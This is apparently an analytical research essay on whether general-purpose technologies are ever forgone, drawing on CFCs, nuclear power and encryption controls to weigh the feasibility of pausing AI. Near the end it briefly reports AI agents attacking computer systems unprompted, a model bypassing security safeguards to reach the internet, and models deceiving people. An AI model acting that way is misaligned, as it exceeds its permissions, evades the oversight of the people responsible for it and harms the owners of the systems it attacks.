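AI Impacts also mentions chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as a case it has not investigated. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids for decades before governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the agreement became a nearly worldwide ban. This is probably the best example of the world giving up something that many industries used, but those industries had found or could find other chemicals for each purpose.

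The collection has the opposite bias to the list of twenty-four. Its researchers searched for cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking around and reading, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often restraint happens. It is also often unclear whether anyone in a position to act was really tempted, because a country may gain a great deal from cleaner air or a cooler climate without any company being able to charge for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

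### Verdicts on the candidates

The first four answers in each row are about the technology as people have treated it so far. The last column gives the point where better evidence would most likely change the verdict.

| Candidate | Feasible? | Did people choose to stop? | Worldwide? | Early signs of general use | Verdict | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Partly; costs also mattered | No | Strong hopes, but mostly for electricity | Slowed, with local refusals | How cheap and versatile reactors would be after fifty more years of learning |
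| Civil nuclear explosions | Yes | Partly; results were also poor | Yes, since 1988 | Weak: mainly moving rock | Probably forgone, but not general-purpose | Whether they would have paid their way without treaties |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Unknown | Doubtful | No ban anywhere | Very strong, if it works | Undecided | Whether the machines are possible |
| Human cloning | Probably | Yes, though few people wanted it | Nearly | Weak | Restraint for one generation, but not general-purpose | Whether demand will grow |
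| Germline editing | Yes, but not yet safely | Yes | Nearly, with one known breach | Speculative | Restraint on one use of a spreading technology | Whether complex traits will ever be editable |
| Gene splicing | Yes | Yes, for certain experiments | Yes, for months | Good | A pause | Little |
| Geoengineering | Probably | Yes, at the research stage | Largely | Weak: one use of great value | Held back so far, but not general-purpose | Whether governments will turn to it as the climate warms |

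## Evidence against restraint that the bias leaves intact

Survivorship bias matters only where cases are missing from the record. Historians can see what people did with technologies they already relied on and how past attempts at control turned out. Opponents of a pause can make a better case from that evidence than from the list of twenty-four general-purpose technologies. They can also argue from incentives without counting past cases.

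### Giving up a technology already in wide use

Historians would know if the whole world had renounced a technology already in wide use, so finding no such decision among the twenty-four is real evidence. Other entries on the list have declined, as the sailing ship did. Iron replaced bronze in most tools and weapons, and steam engines and later electric motors took over the work of water wheels. Each time, something cheaper or more capable did the same job, and people have not given up any of the twenty-four worldwide without such a replacement.

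Hardly anyone has even campaigned to abolish writing or electric power. Once most of an economy depends on a technology, removing it would harm nearly everyone.

In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant claimed that nobody had effectively banned a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology in the past 150 years, and offered up to $1,000 for a counterexample. Another participant named human cloning and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but conceded that neither was exactly what the challenger had in mind. Cloning is the weaker answer because it has never been profitable and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is not binding.

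CFCs are a good answer to the challenge as worded. Refrigerator makers adopted them from the 1930s because older refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide were poisonous, and other industries followed. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrial countries at first promised only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. They tightened the commitment to a near-total ban within a few years, as replacements became available.

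The replacements for CFCs differed by use. Makers of spray cans switched to propane and butane or to hand pumps. Electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with water-based products or changed the soldering so the boards needed no cleaning. Refrigerator makers moved to related gases that harmed the ozone layer less or not at all. The CFCs in asthma inhalers had no ready substitute, so governments exempted that use for years.

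People therefore gave up a family of chemicals but kept the refrigerators, foams and sprays. The ban also helped produce the substitutes, because companies had little reason to develop costlier gases while CFCs were legal. A ban can evidently start before every replacement is ready, but someone has to be able to find one, and it is hard to imagine what would replace electricity or computing.

### Controls on printing, machinery and encryption

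In each of the failed controls that Barnett and colleagues cite, the government wanted to keep using the technology while limiting what other people did with it.

Catholic monarchs in the 15th and 16th centuries licensed printers because they wanted books but not heretical ones. Barnett and colleagues count the policy as a failure because Protestantism grew anyway. That is a demanding test, and the result varied by country. Protestantism made little headway in Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition helped to enforce the censorship, although control of printing was only one of the reasons.

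Britain also kept using its own textile machines while it tried to deny them to foreigners. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States having memorized the design of the spinning machinery, and he was soon building a mill in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted its ban on the emigration of skilled workers in 1824 and its controls on machinery exports in 1843. The controls may have gained British manufacturers some time, but the profits of British mills gave foreign manufacturers a reason to evade the law.

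In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption by classing it as a munition. It also promoted the Clipper chip, a device designed to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials recover the keys. Barnett and colleagues write that the government also prosecuted developers, but the best-known investigation, of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, ended in 1996 without charges. They say the effort collapsed within five years. Sandberg attributes the collapse to the ease of copying algorithms and code and to the growth of trade over the internet.

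From these and other cases, Sandberg concludes that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology in small, cheap facilities that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. He thinks bans can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if a single authority makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he reviewed was watertight.

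Encryption met almost none of these conditions. Online gambling is just as easy to copy, but a 2006 American law had more effect because it barred banks and card companies from processing payments for gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get round it, but it prevented a large market aimed at Americans from developing. Cutting off money worked less well for research on embryonic stem cells. After Congress barred federal funding for most of this research in 1996, private donors and several states paid for it.

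These controls are good evidence that a government cannot keep a useful technology to itself for long. They are weaker evidence about a joint decision to forgo one, because there would then be no foreign mills or printing houses where people could see the technology's benefits.

### Local refusals

Sandberg has specific reasons for doubting the stories of the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on overseas trade. He finds little evidence that the Ottomans banned printing comprehensively, and thinks Europeans may have told the story to explain why the empire seemed backward. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the end of the 15th century, before the sultan authorised a press for Turkish books in 1727.

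The Chinese bans lasted, on and off, from 1371 to 1727. Officials moved people away from the coast, but their main targets were pirates and rebels, and the bans' purpose and strictness changed from one dynasty to the next. The bans also restricted trade rather than a single technology. Neither story is a secure example of a long refusal for defenders of restraint, or of a collapsed one for their opponents.

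Rivalry between states may explain why refusals of this kind ended. Mokyr (2001) observes in *King Kong and Cold Fusion* that nobody could dispute the economic and political advantage that steam-driven gunboats, telegraphs and steel gave the countries that had them.

### The mixed record on nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues chose nuclear weapons as their test of restraint, and the world failed it in the most obvious sense. The United States built the bomb in wartime, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and neither has given it up.

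Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1975, and today nine do. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work on a bomb and stopped. South Africa built six and dismantled them.

Sandberg says that governments could not keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret, but that they could restrict the materials, processes and key components because the engineering is so difficult. He thinks political pressure did more than law to limit the weapons' spread. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, stopped their weapons programs largely because the United States insisted.

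Barnett and colleagues could reply that many of these countries could rely on an ally's bombs instead. This is true of South Korea, though not of South Africa. The record supports their claim that the leading powers will not forgo a decisive weapon once one of them has it, but not the broader idea that a decisive advantage compels every country to adopt a technology.

### The argument from incentives

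The causal argument does not depend on any of these histories, so it would apply even to a technology without precedent. Suppose a technology makes a country's economy grow much faster, or its army much stronger, and nothing else can do the same. A country that abstains will fall behind any country that does not. Each country therefore has a reason to go ahead, even if all of them would rather abstain together.

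The argument assumes that leaders see the advantage early enough to act on it, and that rivals cannot easily detect and punish a country that breaks an agreement. Biological weapons show how much detection matters. The United States renounced them in 1969 and a 1972 treaty banned them, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and Sandberg says it still lacks enforcement, although he thinks the strong taboo is holding back the spread of such weapons for now. Chemical weapons have a treaty with a fairly effective enforcement body. Some states have still acquired and used chemical weapons, but these weapons are much less common than they could be.

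Showing how strong the incentives are in practice still requires past cases, and the choice of cases can mislead. Barnett and colleagues chose printing, industrial machinery, encryption and nuclear weapons knowing how each had turned out. A fair test would include every serious attempt to stop a technology that offered a large, irreplaceable advantage, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

The best-known successes of restraint are open to the same objection. Sandberg's list includes digital tape recorders for consumers, laser weapons designed to blind people, and military weather modification, which was unreliable when the United States tried it in Vietnam. None of these was very valuable, so opponents of a pause can fairly say that people restrain themselves when they give up little by doing so.

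However, a technology may seem to have little value because people stopped it. Suppose there were forty serious attempts to stop a technology, twenty aimed at very valuable technologies and twenty at minor ones, and half of each group succeeded. If historians recognise the value of only two of the ten valuable technologies that people stopped, and classify the other eight as minor, the record will show two successes in twelve attempts against valuable technologies (17 per cent) and eighteen in twenty-eight against minor ones (64 per cent). Restraint would appear to fail more often against valuable technologies, although in this example a technology's value had no effect on whether people stopped it.

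The way to avoid this error is to use estimates of value from before the decision, as with the bomb, but these can also be badly wrong. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls the physicist Richard Seed, who announced in the 1990s that he would clone a human being before anyone could prohibit it. "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will," Seed wrote. A magazine cover in February 2001 predicted a human clone within twelve months. Seed was right that a rival would act if the incentive were strong, but the incentive was weak because so few people wanted a clone.

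The causal argument therefore remains fairly strong. It gives a reason to expect restraint to fail when the advantage is large, visible in advance and hard to get any other way. The chosen examples don't show how large the advantage must be or how far monitoring can offset it.

### Whether somebody else would invent it

If one inventor gives up, another may reach the same result. Barnett and colleagues point out that Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany separately developed jet engines in the late 1930s. "Convergence", a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, mentions 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Edison.

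Merton (1963), a sociologist, notes that historians, engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all drawn attention to such coincidences over the previous century and a half. By 1961 he had found 261 himself. He thought the lists were too short, because a scientist who hears that someone else has published usually drops the work. Kelly quotes him as saying that "all singleton discoveries are imminent multiples." Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, likewise argues that almost every significant new technology was invented by separate teams at nearly the same time.

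People compile these lists of independent discoveries by looking for coincidences. According to Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, the lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do. Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, does better by examining about 190 inventions, but he takes them from a list of inventions that changed the world, which leaves out those that failed.

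Kelly's patent evidence has this problem in an extreme form. He cites a study of American disputes over who invented something first. In 70 per cent of them, both parties could prove they had a working model within a year of each other. But such a dispute arises only if two parties claim the same invention. Clancy counts 1,329 decisions in these disputes, which is 0.02 per cent of the 6.3 million successful patent applications from roughly the same years.

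Clancy and Kelly both draw on a survey of American scientists that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974. About six in ten said that somebody had published their results before them at least once. Kelly treats this as evidence that simultaneous discovery is normal. Clancy looks at the 1.2 per cent who said it had already happened to their current project, assumes that they were on average halfway through, and estimates the risk of being scooped at about 2.5 per cent per project. Both readings can be right, since a scientist works on many projects in a career, but Clancy's figure is the relevant one for a single stopped technology.

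He then asks how long it would take someone else to find an abandoned idea. If the chance of that is r each year, the chance that nobody has found it after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table extends his calculation to longer periods. The lowest rate comes from his rough estimate that others reinvent up to 8 per cent of patented inventions within a decade. The highest is the rate he assumes for ideas whose importance many people can see.

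| Yearly chance that someone else finds the idea | Still unfound after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (patented inventions) | 85% | 67% | 45% |
| 2.5% (typical research papers) | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% (important ideas) | 12% | 0.5% | Almost none |

An important idea is therefore unlikely to stay lost for a century if people keep looking. Clancy has good evidence that important ideas attract competitors. In structural biology, where researchers register the proteins they have worked out, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many entries as the typical group.

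He thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance is clear only in retrospect. These could include some general-purpose technologies, since the range of the computer's uses surprised people. Yet even the computer had a second inventor. Kelly notes that Konrad Zuse had a binary, programmable machine working in Germany in 1941, and that people in Britain and the United States took no notice of it for decades.

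A worldwide ban would change the figures in the table, because it would discourage the other inventors as well. If a ban cut the yearly chance that someone finds an important idea from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance that nobody found it within twenty years would rise from 12 to 82 per cent. Simultaneous invention shows that one person's refusal achieves little, but not what happens if everyone with the skill and equipment refuses.

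### Background knowledge and isolated teams

Kelly's best example is the wartime race to use nuclear energy, because it does not come from a list of coincidences. Seven teams in several countries worked in secret, and six independently found the formula that predicts whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Only two used it in their experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable, but that its form and use were not.

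Those teams had all read the same pre-war physics. Mokyr argues that lists of simultaneous inventions address the wrong question, namely whether someone else would have made the light bulb if Edison had never lived. The better question, for him, is whether other cultures would eventually have made it if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He thinks that without Western knowledge of nature, humanity would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

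This applies less than it may seem to a technology stopped at the laboratory stage, because by then the knowledge exists and has usually spread. Mokyr's other two points are more useful to defenders of restraint. People do not automatically turn knowledge into a working technique, and an economy's preferences help determine which techniques it adopts.

Clancy describes two longer breaks in contact between researchers. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

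Societies that developed without contact are a more severe test. Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, cities laid out in grids, the concept of zero and professional armies. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly claims more broadly that separate continents developed technologies in much the same order, though he admits that nobody can prove this without a time machine.

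The evidence from independent invention is strong for the oldest general-purpose technologies. People domesticated plants independently in several parts of the world, and invented writing more than once. But a list of similarities between the Spanish and the Aztecs leaves out the ocean-going ships, guns and iron tools that only the Spanish had. Barnett and colleagues also include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed, although the Aztecs put it only on toys. For later technologies, such as steam power and electricity, the comparison is impossible because no isolated society was left that might have invented them.

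### The technology completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states the general idea more carefully as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if people do not effectively stop doing science and developing technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Flight, for example, is a capability that people could reach by several technical routes. If governments neglect one route, progress elsewhere may open another, or make the neglected one so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

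Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be possible in principle but too difficult ever to reach. Or people might continue research but never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though they could. The second case is what it means to forgo a technology, so citing the conjecture to prove that people cannot forgo technologies assumes the conclusion.

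The conjecture also sets no deadline, so it allows for long delays. Sandberg mentions the calculating machine that Charles Babbage envisaged in the 1820s. Engineers could probably have built it with the tools of his time, but they had built only most of it by 1991. As Bostrom himself points out, the conjecture also allows for people to obtain a capability and then leave it unused.

Sandberg argues that in a large enough population, some individual or small group, not only a government, will want almost any capability, and that technical work tends to become easier with time. He expects someone to eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, whatever the law says. He also sees this as a good reason for people to coordinate to prevent it.

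Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that early accidents can have lasting effects, because a technology that gets ahead attracts more money and users. People can therefore greatly change the timing, order and details of what they invent. But he suspects that major kinds of technology will turn up eventually, partly because researchers can discover the same regularities in nature by many paths. If he is right, delaying a general-purpose technology for decades is well within people's power, but forgoing one for ever is very difficult.

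## What the corrected argument implies for pausing AI

How much the no-precedent claim matters to a pause depends on which AI systems the pause would stop. Some are already in wide use, so the evidence about giving up a technology after adoption applies to them. But most advocates of a pause worry about systems that don't exist yet. A pause now would stop those systems early, and the historical record is least informative about technologies stopped at that stage.

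### How widely people use AI today

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, calls the wide use of AI "already a fact", but the figures for business are less decisive. By August 2026, the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That month, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

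Jovanovic and Rousseau start a technology's era when it reaches a one per cent share. AI has almost certainly passed that threshold, although the share of firms that use AI at all is a looser measure than the share of horsepower, which they used for electricity. Most firms do not use AI. On the timeline of the imagined superconducting wire, AI is somewhere around year 25, when factories had begun to install the new motors.

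Giving up today's chatbots and coding assistants worldwide would therefore be nearly unprecedented, and it is reasonable to be confident that it won't happen. But few advocates of a pause want that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such a ban could leave ChatGPT in place. People could keep fitting current models into their work, and would mainly notice that the models changed less often.

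### One technology or several

Opponents of a pause can reply that future AI systems are the same technology as current ones. The same companies will build them with similar chips, data centres and methods, partly funded by revenue from today's models. On this view, a pause would interrupt a technology that has already begun to spread.

This is a fair description of the industry, but it doesn't answer the objection to the no-precedent claim. Suppose that in 1800 every government had banned high-pressure steam engines because they were more likely to explode. Low-pressure engines would still have pumped mines and driven mills, but they were too heavy for their power to make a practical locomotive. Historians would still list steam as a general-purpose technology that nobody had forgone, even though the world would have gone without steam railways.

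If AI is one technology, a permanent ban on superintelligence could likewise hold without contradicting the forecast that humanity will not forgo AI, because AI would stay in wide use. Opponents can avoid this by treating superintelligence as a separate technology, but the ban would then stop that technology early, and the list of twenty-four cannot show how often technologies have been stopped early.

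| What counts as the technology | What a halt would mean | What the list of twenty-four shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | People give up tools they already use | Nobody has done this worldwide without a replacement |
| AI, with a limit on its capability | People keep current models but build no better ones | Little, because a technology that people limited in this way could still be on the list |
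| Superintelligence | People stop it before anyone uses it | Almost nothing, because a technology stopped early would not be on the list |
| One company's next model | The model arrives weeks or months late | Nothing, because the list does not record delays |

The aeroplane is a small example of how a technology can be limited and still stay on the list of general-purpose technologies. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003. They stopped mainly because Concorde was expensive to run, though restrictions on supersonic flight over land had also shrunk its market.

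The single-technology view does give some support to the case against a pause. A general-purpose technology has to keep improving, and historians would probably have noticed if the whole world had frozen electricity or the computer at an early stage of use. They know of no such freeze, but hardly anyone tried to impose one, so its absence is weak evidence about whether it could be done.

The view also raises the practical problem of where to draw the line. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would draw it around systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would enforce it by capping the computing power used to train and run AI. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sharpe adopts the same scheme and classes the language models of the time as intelligent and general but not autonomous.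 That classification is now outdated, because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Regulators would now have to draw the line among kinds of system that companies already have.

### From forgoing to pausing

Pausing AI requires much less than forgoing it. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but cannot stop. A pause is such a barrier, so their theory allows for one. The list of twenty-four general-purpose technologies doesn't rule out a pause either, since it doesn't record delays.

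Whether such a delay is worth having is a separate question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Researchers would have to spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He was asking for slower progress, not a halt.

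The claim that humanity will never forgo AI doesn't imply that a pause is futile. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He compares it to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study that behaviour. If he is right, a pause of a year or two would be valuable even if AI then went ahead exactly as Barnett and colleagues expect.

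### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

Some opponents worry that a pause would last too long, which is nearly the opposite of calling it futile. Matthew Barnett raised this worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), two years before he co-wrote the Mechanize essay. He considered legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. By advanced AI he meant systems that could cheaply automate nearly all intellectual work. He put the chance of such restrictions at 10 to 50 per cent.

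Barnett describes three routes to this outcome. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a halt meant to be short, as Germany did after announcing a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011. Or regulators could set rules so strict that they amount to a ban, as he thinks happened with American reactors.

He expects an AI pause to be extended by default. If people fear that a system may hide its intentions, its developers will find it very hard to prove it is safe. Computing power would also accumulate during the pause, so governments might keep putting off lifting it because doing so could cause a sudden jump in capability.

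But Barnett also thinks that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, because any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. He points out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the reward for becoming one is much smaller.

Enforcement would also become harder as training became cheaper. Suppose an international ban raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its old level. Barnett reports that the price of computation has halved every two to three years. At that rate, about 3.5 halvings, or seven to ten years, would cancel the increase. Better algorithms could cancel it sooner. He cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved every nine months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cancel the increase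 in just over two and a half years.

Heninger, who studied American nuclear power for AI Impacts, thinks a long halt can happen without upheaval. No reactor begun after 1978 started up in the United States until 2023, because regulation made new plants uneconomic, and the rest of the economy carried on. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Heninger also expects progress in algorithms to slow during a long AI pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries.

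Heninger's examples are better evidence about national halts than about worldwide ones. When some countries stopped building reactors, others continued, and the technologies that the whole world has left alone for decades had much less to offer than advanced AI might. He accepts that most of his evidence concerns halts of about fifty years and provides little evidence about a halt of a thousand years. He thinks an institution could sustain a halt that long only if it persuaded each new generation that it was worth keeping, and he doubts that a police state would do this better than ordinary regulators.

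A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept totalitarian rule. This seems right for most countries, so the more likely danger of a very long pause is that it would collapse, perhaps suddenly and after a large stock of unused chips has built up.

A pause of a year or two avoids much of this, though not all. On Barnett's figures for hardware and algorithms, the cost of training a given model would fall ten- to thirteenfold in two years if research continued. A model that cost ten billion dollars to train at the start would cost around one billion by the end. Only a few companies and governments could afford that, so inspectors would still have a short list of places to watch. The list would no longer be short after ten years at the same rates.

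### The company pauses of 2026

After its two-week halt in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped training again in September, this time on its most powerful models, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The company said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to similar standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

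Anthropic followed with a delay that it says no incident prompted. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

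The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

These pauses are good evidence against the crudest version of the argument from incentives, which holds that no competitor can pause at all. Two close rivals each held back their most advanced work within about three months, and both accepted that they would lose something by doing so.

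Anthropic's delay is hard to check, however. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to resume. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because it had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

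The delay was also short compared with Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a delay of one or two years would erase the lead, since it would be one to four times as long. A company's willingness to lose six weeks therefore shows very little about whether it, or its government, would accept the longer delay that Amodei thinks valuable.

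Amodei believes companies could gain the time without giving up America's lead by coordinating. By the same arithmetic, a delay of a year or more would preserve that lead only if China also slowed down or limits on chip exports widened the gap. He proposes pursuing both, through safety talks and continued export controls.

A single company's pause also cannot show whether others would join. An article from Fudan University summarises a report that concluded that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less than several stopping together, because its competitors would overtake it. The report proposed a simultaneous halt in several countries, with effective checks.

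American companies may have paused separately partly because of competition law. According to a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, rivals that agreed among themselves to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. If the law is part of the obstacle, the companies would slow down more than they did in 2026 if they were allowed to coordinate.

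### Feasible and desirable are different questions

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility, and it is a reason not to stop unilaterally. The other two are reasons not to want a pause even if everyone would join. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the safety claim without arguing for it.

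Other writers who doubt that AI can be halted disagree about whether to restrain it. Barnett and colleagues think forgoing AI is impossible and would not want to delay it anyway. Suleyman also thinks moratoriums are unlikely, but he wants containment. Their agreement that a halt is unlikely is not evidence for either position on restraint.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban is feasible and urgently needed. They point out that the United States restricts medicines, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing, and conclude that people can impede a technology. In their view, the missing element is an understanding that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their examples show that governments can slow things down at home. But licensing hairdressers gives no foreign power a military advantage, so these cases are a poor guide to a contest between states.

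The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *human level ai is not inevitable*, disputes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He replies that technology comes from human choices, citing gene splicing and human cloning as cases where people held back. He is right that technologies don't get built just because they are possible. But biologists paused gene splicing only for months, and few people wanted clones.

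Sharpe makes a more careful case for restraint because he says where his examples fall short. He cites the treaties that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and nuclear weapons in orbit, then notes that nobody stood to make money from atmospheric tests and that satellites carrying nuclear weapons are fairly easy to detect. AI would be harder to monitor. He thinks a full pause is not feasible at present and would rather have countries agree in advance on the warning signs that should trigger one.

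The politics have changed since he wrote. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

### Estimating the chance of a pause

A forecast should start from leaders' incentives, which are strong but depend on what they believe. Leaders who expect advanced AI to make their country rich and powerful have a reason to break an agreement to pause. They would see no advantage in building it if they came to believe, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that it would kill everyone, including its builders. Most governments are far from believing this, but incidents like those of 2026 could make them take it more seriously.

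The availability of substitutes also matters. Aguirre thinks that AI tools under human control could deliver most of what people want, including better medicine and faster science. Barnett and colleagues disagree, arguing that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They have a point about labour costs, so while tools probably reduce the temptation to build autonomous systems, they do so by less than coal and gas reduced the need for reactors.

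The number of actors favours a pause for now, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Aguirre argues that governments could use this supply chain to verify and enforce limits. The American government was in a much weaker position with encryption, which anyone could copy.

Verification is the most doubtful of the four. Outside evaluators working at a company could confirm that it had stopped a large training run, and Anthropic has begun to let some in. Nobody has arranged anything similar between the United States and China. Small experiments with algorithms would be much harder to detect, and they would matter more with each year a pause lasted.

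On this evidence, a slowdown of up to a year or two among the leading American companies looks achievable if the law requires it, because there are few such companies and the heads of two of them say they want common rules. A worldwide pause of that length is less likely than not, because two rival governments would have to let each other verify compliance. A worldwide halt of more than ten years is even less likely. The bottom of Barnett's range for such a halt, about one in ten, seems more reasonable than the top, because training costs would fall so far in the meantime.

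The list of twenty-four general-purpose technologies should not change estimates of how feasible a short pause is, because the list would look the same whether such pauses were easy or impossible. It deserves a little weight in a forecast about forgoing AI for good. Consider a reader who starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that general-purpose technologies are never forgone and that three in ten are. If historians recognise a tenth of the ones that people stopped, the list should raise the reader's probability for "never" to about 73 per cent. Credible inspections of Chinese and American data centres would justify a much larger change.
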